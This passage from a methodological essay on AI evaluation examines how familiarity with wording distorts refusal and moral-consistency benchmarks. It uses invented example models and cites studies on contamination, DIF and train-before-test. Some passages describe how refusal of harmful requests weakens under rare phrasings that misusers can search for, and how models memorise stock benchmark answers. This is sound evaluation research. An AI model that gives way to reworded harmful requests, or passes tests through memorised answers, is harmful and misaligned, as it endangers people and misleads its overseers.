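| Full rewrite | New sentences with the same facts | The same new sentences, with "five" and "one" exchanged |

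The test should include both small edits and full rewrites because a model might respond only to how much of the text has changed. Such a model would keep its answer after every small edit and might change it after every full rewrite, whatever the edits meant. The point of view should stay the same throughout, since changing it altered many verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. For tests in which the model acts under pressure, a useful edit from *Principled Under Pressure* replaces the sentence that gives the model an incentive with mundane filler and leaves the options unchanged.

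Adding the two rates and subtracting 100 gives a simple score. A model that always repeats its answer has a stay rate of 100% and a move rate of 0%, so it scores 0. A model that answers at random has about 50% on both and also scores about 0. Only a model that does well on both can approach 100. These invented results show how to read the rates:

| | Stock: stay | Stock: move | New: stay | New: move | Likely explanation |
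|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 94% | 88% | A stable value that depends little on familiarity |
| Model B | 97% | 25% | 90% | 85% | Memorised answers to stock dilemmas |
| Model C | 96% | 25% | 95% | 27% | Little sensitivity to meaning in any dilemma |
| Model D | 70% | 70% | 68% | 72% | Strong dependence on wording in any dilemma |

Model B has the highest stay rate on stock dilemmas, so an ordinary consistency test would rank it first. Its score is 22 on stock dilemmas and 75 on new ones, a familiarity gap of −53 points. To find out why it fails, the evaluator can prompt it in a separate conversation to restate the reversed trolley problem. If the restatement has the original numbers, the model missed the edit. If the restatement has the new numbers but the model still gives the usual answer to the dilemma, it has probably learned the answer without connecting it to the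 facts.

With sixty dilemmas of each type, the evaluator can detect only large gaps. If the true move rates were 80% and 60%, the difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a 20-point gap would usually be significant and a 10-point gap usually would not. The 80% agreement rule also excludes contested dilemmas, where models are often least stable. The evaluator can keep those in a separate set and calculate only their stay rate, because people don't agree on which changes should alter the answer.

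The same items can test consistency across languages and contexts. Bilingual reviewers should check that each translation keeps the facts and the severity of the harm, and the evaluator should reword the items in every language, including the original. Reporting results from different tasks separately is better than averaging them, because a model writing on a user's behalf may have good reason to answer differently.

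## Adjusting the score, and deciding when not to

Whether an evaluator should correct a score for a familiarity gap depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a customer service model needs to know how the model will respond to the prompts customers write. A safety team may need to know whether a model still refuses harmful requests in unusual wording. A researcher may want to know which of two models is more disposed to refuse, after accounting for differences in their familiarity with the test's phrases. A correction that helps answer one of these questions can make the score useless for another.

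### One test, two rankings

Suppose two models take a refusal test in which the requests in common wording and those in rare wording have the same meanings and stakes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording | 95% | 88% |
| Rare wording | 70% | 84% |
| Familiarity gap | 25 points | 4 points |
| Overall, with 80% common items | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Overall, with 50% common items | 82.5% | 86.0% |

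The overall score is a weighted average, where w is the share of items in common wording:

overall = w × common + (1 − w) × rare

Model A is 7 points ahead on common wording and 14 points behind on rare wording, so it leads overall when w, the weight on common wording, is above two-thirds.

The 80% figures are the right ones to predict ordinary use if about 80% of real requests use common wording. If 80% is only the mix that the test's writers happened to produce, A's lead reflects their wording habits. Equal shares suit a general claim about refusal in which both kinds of wording count equally, though they don't describe any particular group of users. For deliberate misuse, the rare-wording scores matter more than either average, because people who want harmful help can choose their words and try again. B is clearly better on those scores, at 84% to 70%.

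The overall figures are also the least certain. With 400 common items and 100 rare ones, A's overall lead of 2.8 points is 1.4 standard errors from zero, if we treat the two models' results as independent. A's lead on common wording is 3.6 standard errors from zero, and B's lead on rare wording is 2.4. The evaluator could be fairly confident that the models respond differently to wording, but not confident about which one refuses more overall.

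### When familiarity belongs in the score

Familiarity can play several roles, and each one calls for a different treatment:

| Claim | Role of familiarity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves in ordinary use | One cause of its behaviour among many | Weight the items by real use and leave the rest alone |
| What a developer's training achieved | A route by which the training worked | Leave it in, and test new wording as well |
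| Whether a disposition holds on unfamiliar prompts | Part of the construct | Report the unfamiliar score and the gap |
| Which model has more of the disposition | A confounder | Compare the models at equal familiarity |

A confounder raises one model's score relative to another's for reasons unrelated to the attribute being compared. In tests of ability, this effect can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, controlling for pretraining compute. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on similar tasks, and the differences shrank to about half a point.

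Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come from familiarity with its format. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored models by comparing the probabilities they gave to each full answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorising the questions would not explain why the lead appeared in only one format.

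The same experiment also shows why an evaluator might leave familiarity in. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the task as a mediator, a step on the causal path from a model's being newer to its scoring higher:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect through training on the task

For GSM8K, the estimated indirect effect was 16.8 points and the estimated direct effect was 0.0, with a standard error of 3.2. For MMLU, the estimates were 7.1 and −0.4. A direct effect of several points on GSM8K is still possible, but most of newer models' lead came through training on the task. Someone who wants school problems solved benefits from all 16.8 points, but those points should be subtracted when testing whether newer models make better use of the same computing power.

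Safety training raises the same choice. Suppose a developer trains a model on many descriptions of poisoning, and its refusal rate on requests for help with poisoning rises from 60% to 90%. Comparing the old and new versions at equal familiarity could make the improvement disappear, even though users get a model that refuses more. It is better to keep the unadjusted score and also test the model on requests in new wording. If refusal of those also rises to nearly 90%, the model learned something general about poisoning. If it stays near 60%, the model has probably learned only the phrases used in training.

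Adjusting the score is inappropriate when the claim is that a model refuses harmful requests however people word them. Model A's 70% on rare wording is the result to report, and replacing it with an estimate of what A would have scored on familiar wording would hide the failure. The evaluator can still report separately how often A misunderstood a request, which would help the developer fix the problem.

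### Intended and irrelevant content

A flagged item may be worth keeping if the test was meant to cover whatever causes its differential item functioning (DIF), as with the entrance-test question about childhood illnesses.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for such causes in 42,180 English and mathematics items from American state tests. They trained a language model to use an item's text to predict its DIF between two groups of pupils, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and 4% to 20% for seven other pairs of groups.

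Words such as "summarize", "narrator" and "feelings" predicted an advantage for girls, while "rounded", "decay" and "nearest" predicted one for boys. Maeda and Lu conclude that most of the words reflected minor topics that the test was designed to include. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, writing items will favour girls, and a test without those items would no longer cover writing.

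This conclusion rests on the researchers' reading of the word lists, and some of the words are hard to defend as intended content. "A" and "two" seem to be noise, and names such as John and Karen tended to favour White pupils. The results are also correlations, so deleting "summarize" from an item might leave its DIF unchanged. The items had been carefully screened for bias, and afterwards only 6% showed even moderate DIF between girls and boys. An unscreened refusal benchmark may contain far more irrelevant content.

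Maeda and Lu also suggest that the flags fall on writing items because these are a minority of the test. Likewise, if 80% of a refusal test uses stock phrases, the items with rare wording may look faulty, just as neutral items do when purification fails. Dropping them would make the test depend even more on stock phrases.

Evaluators can make these decisions less arbitrary by finishing a written test plan before anyone looks at the flags. A plan for a refusal test might count recognising a poison by its technical name as part of what the test measures, but not knowing the sentence templates of published benchmarks. The evaluator would then keep an item that some models fail because they don't know the technical name, but rewrite one that they fail because the request lacks the phrase "step-by-step guide".

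Roussos and Stout, in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, recommend forming a hypothesis about what causes DIF and testing the items that share the suspected cause as a bundle. If twenty requests are built on one template, the effect in each may be too small to detect, but the combined effect could be clear.

*Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* explains that DIF occurs only when an item measures an unintended skill and the groups differ in that skill. An evaluator who finds an irrelevant influence can therefore remove it by rewriting the item so that it no longer measures the skill, or by training the language models until they are equal in the skill.

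### Dropping, balancing and reweighting items

Dropping every flagged item is simple but can make a test unusable. In Dhar and colleagues' study of translated benchmarks, it would remove, on average, nearly half of the tested mathematics items and nearly a third of the knowledge items per language. An evaluator who wanted one set of items that worked in every language would lose more. Halving a test increases its standard error by about 40%, and the remaining items may no longer cover the construct. Dropping is best reserved for items with an identifiable fault, such as a wrong answer key or an irrelevant template.

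Balancing the test means writing equal numbers of common and rare items. This prevents stock phrases from dominating the score, but the score then depends on where the evaluator draws the line between common and rare. The same model may score 70% on rare items if "rare" means a phrase that occurs once per billion words, and 80% if it means once per hundred million. The balanced score would then rise although the model hasn't changed.

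Reweighting keeps the existing items and changes how much each kind counts toward the score. To predict ordinary use, the evaluator measures the familiarity of a sample of real prompts and weights each familiarity level by its share of the sample. Prompts with rare wording may also describe new scenarios, so the evaluator should weight combinations of wording and scenario familiarity where possible. A developer with access to real conversations can estimate these weights, while an outside tester may have to report results for several plausible mixes of prompts.

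Weights cannot make up for a shortage of items. In the test with 400 common items and 100 rare ones, model A's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points with the original weights and 2.4 points with equal weights, because the 100 rare items then count for half of the result. With 250 items of each kind, the equal-weight standard error would be 1.6 points. If the test contains no items of some kind, weighting cannot show how the model would respond to them.

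### Estimating the trait at one level of familiarity

The covariate model described earlier adds each item's familiarity to a latent-trait model, so familiarity does not have to be divided into bands. It estimates each language model's trait, θ, where the familiarity measure is zero. The evaluator chooses where zero falls, and that choice can determine how the language models rank.

Suppose the common phrases in the example are 100 times as frequent as the rare ones, and all the items are otherwise equally hard. Converting the pass rates to log-odds and drawing a straight line between them gives:

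| Familiarity set to zero at | Model A: θ (pass rate) | Model B: θ (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare wording | 0.85 (70%) | 1.66 (84%) |
| Midpoint on the logarithmic scale | 1.90 (87%) | 1.83 (86%) |
| Average of a test with 80% common items | 2.53 (93%) | 1.93 (87%) |

B is well ahead with the first choice, the models are almost level with the second, and A is well ahead with the third. "Adjusted for familiarity" therefore means little unless the evaluator states the level of familiarity and each model's slope. The midpoint result differs from the equal-share averages of 82.5% and 86.0% because it predicts behaviour on wording of intermediate frequency. This test contains no such wording, so the prediction relies entirely on the straight line.

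Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would be even worse, because it would leave the ranking unchanged even though A depends on familiarity far more than B does. It would also be wrong where familiarity has opposite effects on different items, as it may for the copyright items and direct requests in HarmBench.

### Reporting the gap and the worst result

The familiarity gap requires no assumptions about how people use the model, but it does not measure good behaviour. A model that refuses 50% of harmful requests in either wording has a gap of zero but is much less safe than model A. The gap should always appear beside the scores it comes from.

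For refusal of very dangerous requests, the lowest stratum score may be the one that matters, since a user needs only one unusual phrasing that works. However, the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that stratum's true refusal rate. If a model truly refuses 80% of requests in each of five strata, and each stratum has 50 items, the lowest observed score will average about 73%, and it would be lower still with more strata. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use half of the items to find the weakest stratum and the other half to estimate its score.

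### Training every model before the test

An evaluator can equalise exposure by giving every model the same training on the task before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without the extra training and about 88% of the time with it (average rank correlations, Kendall's τ, of 0.52 and 0.76).

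The rankings could have become more consistent because the extra training revealed a real underlying quality, or because it imposed an order of its own. Some evidence favours the first explanation. Base models that predicted recent text better before the extra training also tended to rank higher after it, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, so the argument is weaker for the kind of model most people use.

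The extra training has to resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points after the training. They suggest that the training questions were a poor match, because most had four answer options and MMLU-Pro has ten. A gap that remains after the training may therefore reflect a real difference or unsuitable training data.

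Choosing the data is a problem even when plenty is available. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained copies of one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, then differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs only one example with a known answer:

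1. The model practises on that example, and reinforcement learning rewards correct responses.
2. The model practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the training rewards those that match its most common answer.

Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. The gap almost vanished once every model had received the extra training. Some of the 27 points may reflect differences in prompts and settings between the published results, but the original model's first score clearly understated its ability.

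The method did not remove the lead of models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It did raise the rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. To check whether practising on the test's own questions inflated scores, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the rest. Scores on the two halves were almost the same. On GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

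All of these experiments measured ability, and the method would not work for refusal without major changes. If a model refuses a request in 60% of its responses, refusal is its most common answer, so the second step would push it towards refusing every time. A model that refuses 40% of the time would move towards never refusing. The training would turn a 20-point difference into nearly 100 points. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step on a medical benchmark, a small Qwen model similarly learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

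Fine-tuning the models on examples of refusal would be no better, because it would teach the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. An evaluator could instead train every model on harmless text that contains the test's rare words and formats, and then measure refusal. A second copy of each model, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would show how much refusal changes from further training alone. If model A's refusal of requests with rare wording rose from 70% to 90% in the copy trained on the test's words and formats, but stayed at 70% in the copy trained on unrelated text, unfamiliar wording would be the likely cause of its low score.

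Even if this experiment succeeded, its results would apply to a fine-tuned model that nobody uses. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend their method as a complement to direct testing, which better predicts how a model will behave on release. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so the comparison may have to leave out the most important ones.

### A reporting checklist

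Readers will often have a different question from the evaluator's, so a report should let them calculate their own answer. It should include:

- the claim that the score supports, and the users or prompts it applies to;
- the familiarity measure, the corpus behind it, and the results of checking it against a second corpus;
- the unadjusted score in each familiarity stratum, with the number of items and a confidence interval;
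- the weights behind any overall score, the reason for them, and the mix at which the ranking would change;
- the familiarity gap from matched pairs, with misunderstood prompts counted separately;
- every item flagged for DIF, the anchors used, and the reason for keeping, rewriting or dropping it;
- scores before and after any extra training, with the training data;
- the model version, system prompt, randomness setting, scorer and test date;
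- the date when each item became public, or a statement that it is still private.

For the two models in the example, a short summary could read, "A refuses more requests in common wording (95% vs. 88%), and B refuses more in rare wording (84% vs. 70%). A refuses more overall if more than two-thirds of requests use common wording." A single adjusted score would leave out most of this information.

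### Renewing the items

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but its items may then end up in later models' training data. Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its popular leaderboard for open models in June 2024, partly because newer models showed signs of contamination. In a passage quoted by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Hugging Face staff single out two benchmarks that had appeared in some instruction-tuning datasets: GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

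Developers also have a reason to train for a published test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend effort on raising their scores without improving their models. It proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks, meaning that whatever efforts developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own. If the organiser instead tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by underlying quality. The analysis only partly fits honesty and refusal, because training a model to pass a refusal test may also make it refuse more elsewhere.

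School testers have a routine for replacing items. In the state tests that Maeda and Lu studied, pupils answered 20 to 35 scored items and up to 10 new ones that didn't count. The testers used the results to check the new items before scoring anyone on them. About 30% of the items in the collection were no longer in use, some because they had failed this check and others because the testers had released them to the public.

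An evaluator of language models could do the same by adding a batch of private, unscored items to each round of testing. Items that work well would replace the oldest scored ones, which the evaluator could then publish. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half, so new items in the old format may still be familiar to a model. The replacements should therefore include new scenarios and formats as well as new wording.

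Private items also help evaluators detect when exposure has inflated scores on published ones. Suppose models released before publication pass 80% of both sets, while later models pass 92% of the published items and 86% of the private ones. The shared rise of 6 points may be real improvement, but the further 6 points on the published items probably come from exposure. Private items stop being useful for this comparison once they leak, and testing a closed model sends them to its developer's servers. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep or train on them, the evaluator should treat those items as exposed to that developer's later models.

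Some private items should stay in the test from one round to the next to keep scores comparable. If the same model passes as many of these shared items as before but its overall score falls by 5 points, the new items are probably harder.
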